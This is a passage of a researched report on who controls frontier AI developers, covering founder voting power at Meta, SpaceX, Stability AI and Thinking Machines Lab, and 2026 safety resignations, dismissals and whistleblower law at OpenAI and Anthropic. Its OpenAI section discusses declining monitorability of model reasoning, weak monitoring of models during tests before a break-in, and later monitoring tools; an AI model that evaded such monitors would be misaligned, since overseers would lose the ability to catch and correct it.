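DeepMind's founders tried to prevent this when they sold the company by asking for an ethics board to oversee its technology and a ban on military uses. Google never published the board's membership. By most accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk present.

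The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their ideas included a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could have refused to sign. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind, paid its researchers and supplied its computing power. The founders could still have threatened to leave, but they would have had to start again without most of the technology. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring had leverage similar to the founders' before the sale, and used it to get their terms in writing.

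In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. He now leads the development of Gemini, Google's most important family of models. This probably gives him more influence over AI than he would have had running an independent DeepMind, but only as long as Pichai keeps him in the job.

### Two protests at Google

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Pichai to end the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

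In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. TIME reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful response. A month before the letter, Google had fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel's government.

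The 2018 protest had several advantages. Far more people signed, the contract was small by Google's standards, and it was coming up for renewal, so the company could give way without breaking an agreement. By 2024 Google was pursuing much larger government contracts and had shown that it would fire protesters.

Even the successful protest had no permanent effect. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, eleven years after he and his co-founders had asked Google for a ban on military use. He may sincerely have changed his mind about defence work, but employees had no way to hold Google to a promise it had made to them voluntarily.

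### How dual-class companies age

Dual-class shares are becoming more common. They featured in 41% of US stock-market listings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures that Lichtenberg takes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Ritter also looked at how technology companies that listed from 1980 onwards performed in the three years after listing. Those with dual-class shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, and those with a single class did 2.4 points worse.

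This does not show that the extra votes caused the success. Founders with the most promising companies can demand better terms from investors, so dual-class companies may have been stronger from the start. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder's judgement gets worse.

Research over longer periods is less favourable. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared US dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were valued more highly when they listed, but this premium faded and became a discount after roughly six to ten years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented an analysis of 157 companies that had listed with dual-class shares. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent extra votes traded at a significant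 discount to those whose extra votes had an end date.

Findings like these support the council's seven-year limit, but they are averages, and Alphabet has remained very successful more than twenty years after Google's listing. They also measure only shareholders' gains and losses. A company could make its investors rich while releasing models that endanger everyone else, and its share price would not reflect the danger until the harm cost the company money.

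### Patience and its price

Meta's board defends Zuckerberg's voting control by arguing that it lets the company focus on the long term, and the argument has some merit. According to NorthStar's proposal, alarm about Meta's AI spending wiped $214 billion off its market value in October 2025. A chief executive without such control might have cut the budget to save their job, but Zuckerberg did not have to. He could also hold back a dangerous model for a year even if investors complained. Altman would find that harder, because his directors and staff could both turn against him.

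Founders can also use this freedom to go faster, and so far they mostly seem to have done so. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion, more than three times what it spent on rockets and satellites combined. An outside investor who thought this reckless could do little except sell their shares.

Bebchuk and Kastiel address their criticism to readers who already think Musk is the best person to run SpaceX. A brilliant leader may still take too much for himself, and the charter allows Musk to keep business opportunities that come to the company. He was 54 when they wrote, and they ask whether he will still be suitable at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to heirs or trustees whom the prospectus does not name. Musk is also free to spend his time elsewhere, as he did while running Tesla, when he bought Twitter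 and later worked for the US government.

A leader's incapacity is especially serious at an AI developer. Shareholders of a car company can usually survive several years of bad decisions and recover some of their money afterwards. But if Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe within three years is roughly right, an AI developer may not have years to notice that its leader's judgement has failed, and a seven-year limit on founders' votes could come too late.

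It would be quicker to take only one decision away from the founder. Meta or SpaceX could set up a committee like OpenAI's with the power to halt risky releases, and bar the founder from removing its members. The FTC's privacy order shows that a regulator can impose something like this on a controlled company. Zuckerberg could still decide Meta's strategy and spending, but he could not replace the committee's members when they disagreed with him about a dangerous model.

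### What still binds them

Researchers have some power because few people can do their work. Meta hired some of those who left xAI, according to Wayt. But a founder with enough money can usually replace people who leave one at a time, and employees who want to work with the largest computing clusters have only a few companies to choose from.

Lenders have limited influence over SpaceX and Meta. SpaceX owed $20 billion on a bridge loan due in September 2027, and its credit agreements restrict the dividends it can pay. Its banks might have been able to demand changes before the listing, but the company expected to have about $90 billion in cash after it, enough to repay the loan several times over. Meta made $83 billion in operating profit in 2025, so it does not depend on lenders' goodwill either.

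Large customers can take their business elsewhere. Anthropic could stop renting SpaceX's computing capacity, which would hurt the AI division's revenue, but it has no obvious reason to do so over the safety of a competitor's models. The US government has more ways to apply pressure, because SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio spectrum, and NASA and the Defense Department are major customers. However, the government depends on SpaceX for most of its launches, and an agency that withheld a rocket licence because it disliked Grok would probably lose in court.

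Regulators have had more success when they targeted the AI product. In January 2026 users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X, the social network that carries it. Within days X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The regulators could cut off the company's access to users even though they had no say over who ran it.

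## Stability AI and Thinking Machines Lab: founders with formal control who lost investors or staff

Meta can fund itself, and SpaceX raised tens of billions of dollars in its public listing. A founder with similar legal protection but little revenue still needs money from investors and researchers to build models. Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024, although nobody had the votes to dismiss him. Mira Murati reportedly has even firmer control of Thinking Machines Lab. She still runs the company, but four of her five co-founders have left.

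### Coatue tries to remove Mostaque

Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI in London in 2019. The company became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. That September, Coatue, a New York hedge fund, and the venture-capital firm Lightspeed led a $101 million investment at a valuation of $1 billion, ten times the valuation smaller investors had accepted weeks earlier. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) describes how his relationship with the two firms broke down, drawing on interviews with 20 people and hundreds of pages of documents.

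Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, joined the board after the deal. By the end of January 2023 he was telling the company to hire a new chief executive, but he could not force it to do so because Mostaque had a majority of the shareholders' votes and controlled the board. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that there was no mechanism for removing him.

Lightspeed later told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions. That autumn, Lightspeed's partner gave up his role as a board observer, reportedly because he disagreed with the company's direction. Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October. One person attributed the decision to a conflict of interest over a new investment by the chipmaker Intel.

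On 24 October Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders demanding that Mostaque resign and that the company negotiate a sale. Coatue also asked how much Stability had paid Mostaque, his wife and two other executives, and wanted non-executive directors to approve any future bonuses. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments. By then he and two of his executives held three of the four remaining board seats, so the board's approval had become a weak check.

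The demand failed but still hurt the company. Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on the letter that November, so prospective investors could read that one of Stability's largest backers wanted its chief executive gone. Coatue and Lightspeed had already invested, so they had little leverage except over the next funding round, which Stability badly needed.

### About ten days of cash

A forecast from October 2023 put Stability's costs at $153 million for the year, of which $99 million was for computing and $54 million for staff, against income of $11 million. It had less than $4 million in cash, according to The Decoder, citing Forbes. If the costs and income were spread evenly over the year, the company was losing

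($153 million − $11 million) / 12 ≈ $11.8 million

a month, so $4 million would have lasted about ten days. Intel reportedly put in $20 million, which would have covered less than two months at that rate, and the hardware maker Supermicro also invested. Stability cut its spending too. It was down to $8 million a month around the time Mostaque left, according to *Instability at Stability AI*.

Mostaque spent part of 2023 seeking a much larger investment, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, though he disputes that there were formal valuation talks. That June, Forbes accused him of exaggerating his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that he kept promising prospective investors access to confidential documents "in two weeks". Mostaque said that existing and strategic investors who asked for access received it.

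Mostaque's voting control probably made these doubts more damaging. An investor who is unsure about a chief executive may still invest if the board can replace that person later. At Stability, a new investor would have had to trust Mostaque or not invest.

Stability was also losing staff. Ed Newton-Rex, who led its work on audio models, left in 2023 because he objected to its approach to copyright. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, who had worked on the research behind Stable Diffusion, also left, according to SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024). Losing them was especially serious because Stability gave its models away. Competitors could download Stable Diffusion, so much of the company's advantage lay in employing the people who could build the model's successor.

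### Mostaque's reasons for leaving

Stability announced Mostaque's resignation on 22 March 2024. He also left the board, and two executives became interim co-chief executives. Mostaque wrote on X that his shares had a majority of the votes and "full board control", and that he had stepped down because the "concentration of power in AI is bad for us all" (reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). The company said he was leaving to work on decentralised AI. A few days later he gave Mathews and Garfinkle a different reason, that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business".

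Fortune (2024), carrying another Bloomberg report, connected the resignation to his quarrels with investors and the departure of senior staff.

Mostaque was very likely right that nobody could have dismissed him, since Coatue had tried and failed. His stated concern about concentrated power is less convincing as a full explanation for his resignation. Resigning did not disperse that power, because he kept his shares. If this was his main worry, he could have given up some of his votes or added independent directors while still running the company. The shortage of money and researchers explains the timing much better.

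Investors did not necessarily force Mostaque out. He stayed for five months after Coatue's letter, and a former employee said he had sometimes told investors he would step down. Although his voting control could not make the job worth keeping, it let him choose when to leave.

### A board vote that always wins

Murati supplied much of the evidence for Altman's dismissal in 2023, then backed his return. She launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It had about 30 employees, with Barret Zoph as chief technology officer and John Schulman as chief scientist, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025).

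That spring the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was negotiating to lead a $2 billion investment. The reported terms gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. Garfinkle (2025) asked other investors for their views on these terms in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*.

Suppose the board has five directors. The other four have one vote each, so Murati has five and wins 5 to 4 even if they all oppose her. If investors add two directors, the others have six votes and she has seven. With *n* other directors, she has

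*n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes

which is always a majority. She can lose only if she chooses not to vote, or if the rules bar her from voting on a matter such as her own dismissal.

Zuckerberg would have to replace directors who had dismissed him, whereas Murati could defeat the motion at the meeting.

The founding team's shares were reportedly to carry 100 votes each. At ten votes a share, founders need more than 9.1% of the shares to outvote everyone else, but at 100 votes they need only

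1/101 ≈ 1%

The investment closed in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. The company declined to comment on the reported terms, which may differ from the final ones.

Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures saw the weighted vote as a practical way to stop investors from taking over the board, since they tend to gain seats with each funding round until they outnumber everyone else. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as whether to sell the company.

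Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why an investor might accept it anyway. If the company failed, a firm like Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars for the team, and investors could get their money back. If it succeeded, they might own part of the next Google.

In June 2026 Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). That argument is hard to reconcile with her holding a vote that overrides her own board, unless she mainly meant checks from outside the company.

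### Four co-founders leave

Butler assumed that a buyer would take the whole team and pay the company for it. OpenAI and Meta instead hired people a few at a time, which gave the investors nothing. Andrew Tulloch, one of the six co-founders, left for Meta in late 2025.

On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and named Soumith Chintala the new technology chief. Minutes later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI along with Luke Metz, another co-founder, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz (Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit*). Two more researchers left the next day. The Decoder counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI.

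The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. The technology publication Core Memory reported that Murati told her staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo also said that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Kahn and Goldman (2026) could not get an on-the-record response from Zoph or either company for *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

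Both accounts could be right about the sequence of events, since an employer may dismiss someone for misconduct in the same week that the person talks about quitting. Each company also had a reason to prefer its own version. Murati had to reassure investors and staff, while OpenAI was about to give Zoph a senior job. Without published evidence, outsiders have no good way to decide between them.

Lilian Weng, a fourth co-founder, left at the end of July. She said that the stress had become too much for her health and that she did not want to be a co-founder in her next job. OpenAI confirmed almost immediately that she was returning to lead a research team whose work includes using AI to improve AI. 虎嗅网's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) points out that her reasons for leaving are compatible with the new job, because she was giving up open-ended responsibility for a company,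 not AI research.

Her departure left Murati and Schulman as the only remaining co-founders. Thirteen of the 42 founding employees, about 31%, had left, though the total workforce had grown to more than 150 people, according to The American Bazaar.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and little about the exits suggests a protest. Some offers to founding members reached nine figures. Google and Meta could also offer shares that employees could quickly sell, and OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing stock-market listings. Thinking Machines Lab had far less computing power and just one product, a tool for customising other developers' models. Some staff had been frustrated with the direction of its products, although the same researcher said the company had since dealt with this.

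The researcher also suspected that Simo wanted to make it harder for Thinking Machines Lab to raise money, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. If so, OpenAI could weaken a competitor's chief executive by hiring her colleagues, without owning any shares in her company. Nobody has confirmed that motive, and OpenAI had good reason to want experienced researchers regardless of the effect on Thinking Machines Lab.

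### Why Murati could stay

The biggest difference between the two founders was how much money their companies had. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025, enough to cover losses at Stability's 2023 rate for 14 years. Thinking Machines' own costs are surely much higher than Stability's were, but it could keep hiring while people left. Stability had to cut its spending as competitors such as Midjourney and OpenAI released better image generators.

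Murati also kept finding investors. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" from Nvidia and said it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that by September the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. These details came from a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its own investors. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко) reported that the company was still preparing to raise the money in early November.

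The departures may still have hurt her fundraising. The company had been seeking a valuation of $50 billion when Zoph left, and investors reportedly grew uneasy that week. Ten months later it had not completed the round, and the valuation under discussion was about a fifth lower. Other things changed over those months, so the departures may not explain the whole drop.

Thinking Machines Lab seems to have depended less on a few researchers than Stability did. In July 2026, six months after Zoph and Metz left, it released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. But much of the work may have been under way before they left, and Weng was still there, so it is too early to say how well the company will do without them.

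Competing employers threatened Murati more than they seem to have threatened Mostaque, but she kept her job. This suggests that a founder with control can survive losing colleagues as long as somebody will pay for replacements. Musk's experience at xAI also supports this, since he stayed while all eleven co-founders left. But two cases are too few to establish why the outcomes differed, because Mostaque lost money, researchers and investors' trust at about the same time, and he was looking for funds in 2023, when AI companies could raise far less than in 2026.

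Murati may still lose some of her control. Garfinkle expects investors to ask for more conventional terms in later rounds if a company's performance is mediocre. Nvidia could not outvote Murati, but as her chip supplier and potentially her largest new investor, it could refuse to invest unless she gave up her extra board vote. If she refused, she would need to find another investor willing to provide about $3 billion.

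### What carries over to larger companies

Stability and Thinking Machines Lab are poor guides to how a large developer would cope with resignations. Losing three researchers was a crisis for Stability, but Anthropic employs thousands of people and could keep working if a competitor hired a dozen of its best scientists. A rival's job offers would threaten the chief executive of a company that size only if they reached a large part of the staff at once, as Microsoft's did at OpenAI in 2023.

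Other developers can face the same financial pressure if they have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion are about twelve times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It is far from Stability's position, because it can spread the commitments over several years while its revenue grows, and its listing raised plenty of cash. But if growth stopped, its founders would have to satisfy lenders and new investors however many votes they held.

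Little of the pressure on either founder was about safety. Coatue's complaints were about leadership and finances, and the researchers who left Thinking Machines Lab mostly seem to have wanted better pay or a different job.

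## Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026: resignations, dismissals and protection for whistleblowers

In autumn 2026, several people left Anthropic and OpenAI over safety, or lost their jobs in disputes they linked to safety. None of them had a vote on who ran either company. They had inside knowledge, but the law protected them only if they shared it with certain people.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger stays

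Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he said the developers were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he also warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly.

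Anthropic probably could not have kept Coxon with a small concession, because he objected to the race between AI developers, which no developer can end alone. By contrast, when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that his team lacked computing power, which the company could have supplied.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its alignment methods, was almost as alarmed. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he considered current models low-risk, and he stayed. He and Coxon seem to have disagreed less about the size of the danger than about how an employee should respond. Hubinger made these statements while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and there is no sign that the company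 punished him.

Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned. A few days later, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced models, and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. This is the closest thing to a response from the company's leadership, but Coxon's resignation probably did not cause it. Amodei had other reasons to write, including the Hugging Face break-in that July, and a chief executive probably doesn't settle a position like that in a few days. The resignation may have affected the timing, and it did give Amodei a more attentive audience.

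### Should safety-minded staff leave?

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The second claim has some support, since OpenAI paused frontier training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But both decisions came before the public criticism, and OpenAI has not announced any policy change in response.

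On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter two years earlier, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He is among the most respected AI researchers, so employees who already had doubts probably took his advice seriously.

The effect of following it depends on a person's job. The departure of a pretraining researcher like Coxon takes away someone who makes the company's models more capable, while a safety researcher might have found out what was wrong with those models. A competitor may hire the person who leaves, in which case the industry moves just as fast.

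People who stay can see unreleased models and influence decisions about them. OpenAI's staff ran the evaluations that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released, and no outsider could have done this on the same schedule. Employees can also organise. In 2026, 394 people at OpenAI signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, whereas only four current employees had signed the 2024 letter. The possibility that nearly 400 people might leave together puts much more pressure on a chief executive than a single resignation does.

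However, managers can ignore the people who stay. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress, citing the New York Times, allege that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees reportedly said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI's leaders overruled the people best placed to prevent the break-in.

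For most safety researchers, staying still seems better than resigning, because they are hard to replace and the work will continue without them. But this is true only if they can raise problems without losing their jobs. In the week before Bengio's essay appeared, OpenAI's employees had reason to question whether they could.

### OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Jasmine Wang had co-led its programme on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough.

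Korbak and Balesni also studied monitorability, which is whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. They thought it was getting worse. A month before the dismissals, The Information had published leaked information about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra models and concerns about the technique.

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident and did not publish any evidence.

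The three researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak says managers told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
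- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had been arranging a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a joint account on 8 October in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said it had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit models that people cannot monitor. They also did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies on working with outsiders "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

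More of OpenAI's suspicions became public in mid-October. The company had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had also analysed the break-in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs, which the three deny. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks because one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals, accused of bugging a room where executives met.

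The use of disappearing messages proves very little, because many people who work on security use them routinely and Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman in much the same way. But without a record of the messages, OpenAI cannot show what the researchers told Greenblatt unless it has other evidence, and the researchers cannot show that it was harmless.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), accuses OpenAI of hypocrisy. Altman had called it "a great idea" to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and less than three weeks later the company dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The criticism is fair in Korbak's case, if his account is right, but it is less persuasive as a general rule, because a company can give auditors access and still expect its employees not to decide for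 themselves which secrets to send them.

OpenAI's position would be much stronger if its policies were as clear as it claims. An employee who breaks a written rule against discussing model designs on a personal phone has weak grounds for complaint, but one who improvised during an unprecedented investigation, while managers were still working out the rules, would normally get a warning first. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened without seeing the policies or the investigation's findings. Both sides may be partly right, since a manager can be quicker to punish a real mistake by someone whose contacts with outside groups are inconvenient.

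### The board's part, and Congress's

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with safety organisations. They also asked for the letter to be shared widely inside OpenAI.

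Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had discussed his project with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. They also mentioned a rumour that someone had shared a "board-level memo", and said that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. Managers may therefore have suspected the three of leaking something written for the directors. There is no account of the board approving the dismissals or being consulted about them.

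The committee does not hire or dismiss staff, but it can ask OpenAI's management for information. Paul Christiano, who had joined it a few weeks earlier, is unusually well placed to judge the work because METR began as a project of the research centre he founded, though others might see that connection as a reason for a different member to take the lead. The committee has not publicly said whether it looked into the case. If it did not, its members missed a chance to find out whether management was removing one of their sources of information.

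Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the dismissals "outrageous" as soon as they became public. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three dismissed people had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

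A letter from members of Congress has no legal force, and according to the lawmakers, OpenAI's reply to Casar in August left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face break-in, its new monitoring tools flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Those employees had reportedly asked for better monitoring, so someone at OpenAI had come to agree with them, but only after the break-in.

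OpenAI's own staff may have drawn a different lesson. The three researchers said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The researchers had an obvious interest in saying so, but fear would be a natural reaction to losing three colleagues in a day without an explanation. Directors would also find that fear hard to detect, because frightened employees rarely report it.

### What the law protects

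Before 2024, many OpenAI employees could lose their equity if they criticised the company after leaving. OpenAI has dropped that threat. California later passed SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

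| | Whom it protects | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, and legal costs |
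| EU rules | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

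In California, a "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so an honest mistake does not remove the protection. The European rules also let people go public if they have reported a breach and the authorities have failed to act, or if the danger to the public is imminent.

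The three dismissed researchers probably count as protected employees under SB 53, since all three worked on safety. But they talked to private parties, Greenblatt and METR, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups. Nolan (2026) reports his view in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* and agrees that the three would probably not legally qualify as whistleblowers.

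The researchers would have a better claim if OpenAI had punished them for something they told their superiors. They would first have to show that an internal warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is hard to meet, especially if some of the company's evidence was in messages that no longer exist. But the researchers have not publicly identified such a warning, and OpenAI's lawyers would quote their letter, which says that until their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly".

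The researchers' defence is also hard to reconcile with a whistleblower claim. They say they disclosed nothing confidential to outsiders, so they can hardly ask a court to protect them for doing so. In effect, they allege that OpenAI dismissed them unfairly for doing their jobs. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so unfairness alone would not make the dismissals unlawful.

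The European rules would probably not help them either. They apply through the national laws of EU member states, which are unlikely to cover someone employed in California. Even in Europe, a private conversation with a researcher is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. The federal bill has the same gap, so passing it would not protect anyone in the position OpenAI says these three were in.

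Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. There is a good argument for this, since almost anyone can found such a group, and a developer needs to keep some secrets from competitors and foreign governments. But regulators may not have enough experts to understand a warning about a model's reasoning, while METR and Redwood plainly do. Legislators could protect employees who give safety information to an evaluator their company has hired, as long as the information concerns what the evaluator is investigating. That would cover Korbak's conversations with METR about the break-in, but not sending model designs to a friend.

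SB 53 may do more through a less prominent rule, which requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to pass the reports and the company's responses to its officers and directors at least every quarter. If the two employees who warned about monitoring had used such a channel, OpenAI's directors should have heard the warning within three months, whatever the executives thought of it. Without one, directors learn of an objection only if the chief executive or the employee decides to tell them. The report might still have reached them too late to prevent a break-in in July.

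The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the most useful person for a California whistleblower to approach. He issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals, in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Unlike Casar and his colleagues, he can go to court if the company does not answer. SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop protected employees from giving him information covered by the law. An employee who had taken the same concerns to Bonta's office instead of Greenblatt would have been much better protected.

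### Departures for other reasons, and Brockman's larger role

Many senior people left OpenAI in 2026 without a public quarrel over safety. Parekh, summarising an article in The Verge, lists three who left in April: the head of the video generator Sora, the vice-president for science and the technology chief for business applications. OpenAI closed the science division at about that time and moved its small team into the group that makes Codex, its coding product, so the science vice-president's departure looks like the result of a reorganisation.

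Fidji Simo, who had announced Barret Zoph's return to OpenAI in January, and the head of marketing both went on medical leave and later left. Simo formally stepped down in July. In August Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, announced he was leaving to start something new.

A dismissal that became public in February is harder to classify. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, cites a Wall Street Journal report about a senior safety executive who had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The week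 that report appeared, a researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans, which she feared could be used to manipulate people.

The executive's case shows another gap in SB 53. A chatbot feature that harms many users slightly and some seriously is still unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. An older California law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, might apply to her warning about child exploitation. It would not protect an employee who objects to a legal product.

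The ordinary departures changed how OpenAI is run more than the protests did. Greg Brockman took over product development when Simo went on leave, and a reorganisation then gave him nearly all of the commercial business. When Dresser left, the company's press release quoted Brockman instead of Altman. Asked on CNBC about the turnover, Brockman said, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant."

Parekh thinks this was mostly deliberate preparation for a stock-market listing, since it removed layers of management and some very large salaries. Altman and Brockman may well see it that way. But it also left OpenAI's directors with fewer senior people to hear from. In 2023 they learned about Altman's conduct largely from two executives, Sutskever and Mira Murati. By August 2026, Altman received much of the information that Murati's successors would have had through Brockman, who had sided with him in 2023.

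## Public promises by chief executives and the White House accord of 2026

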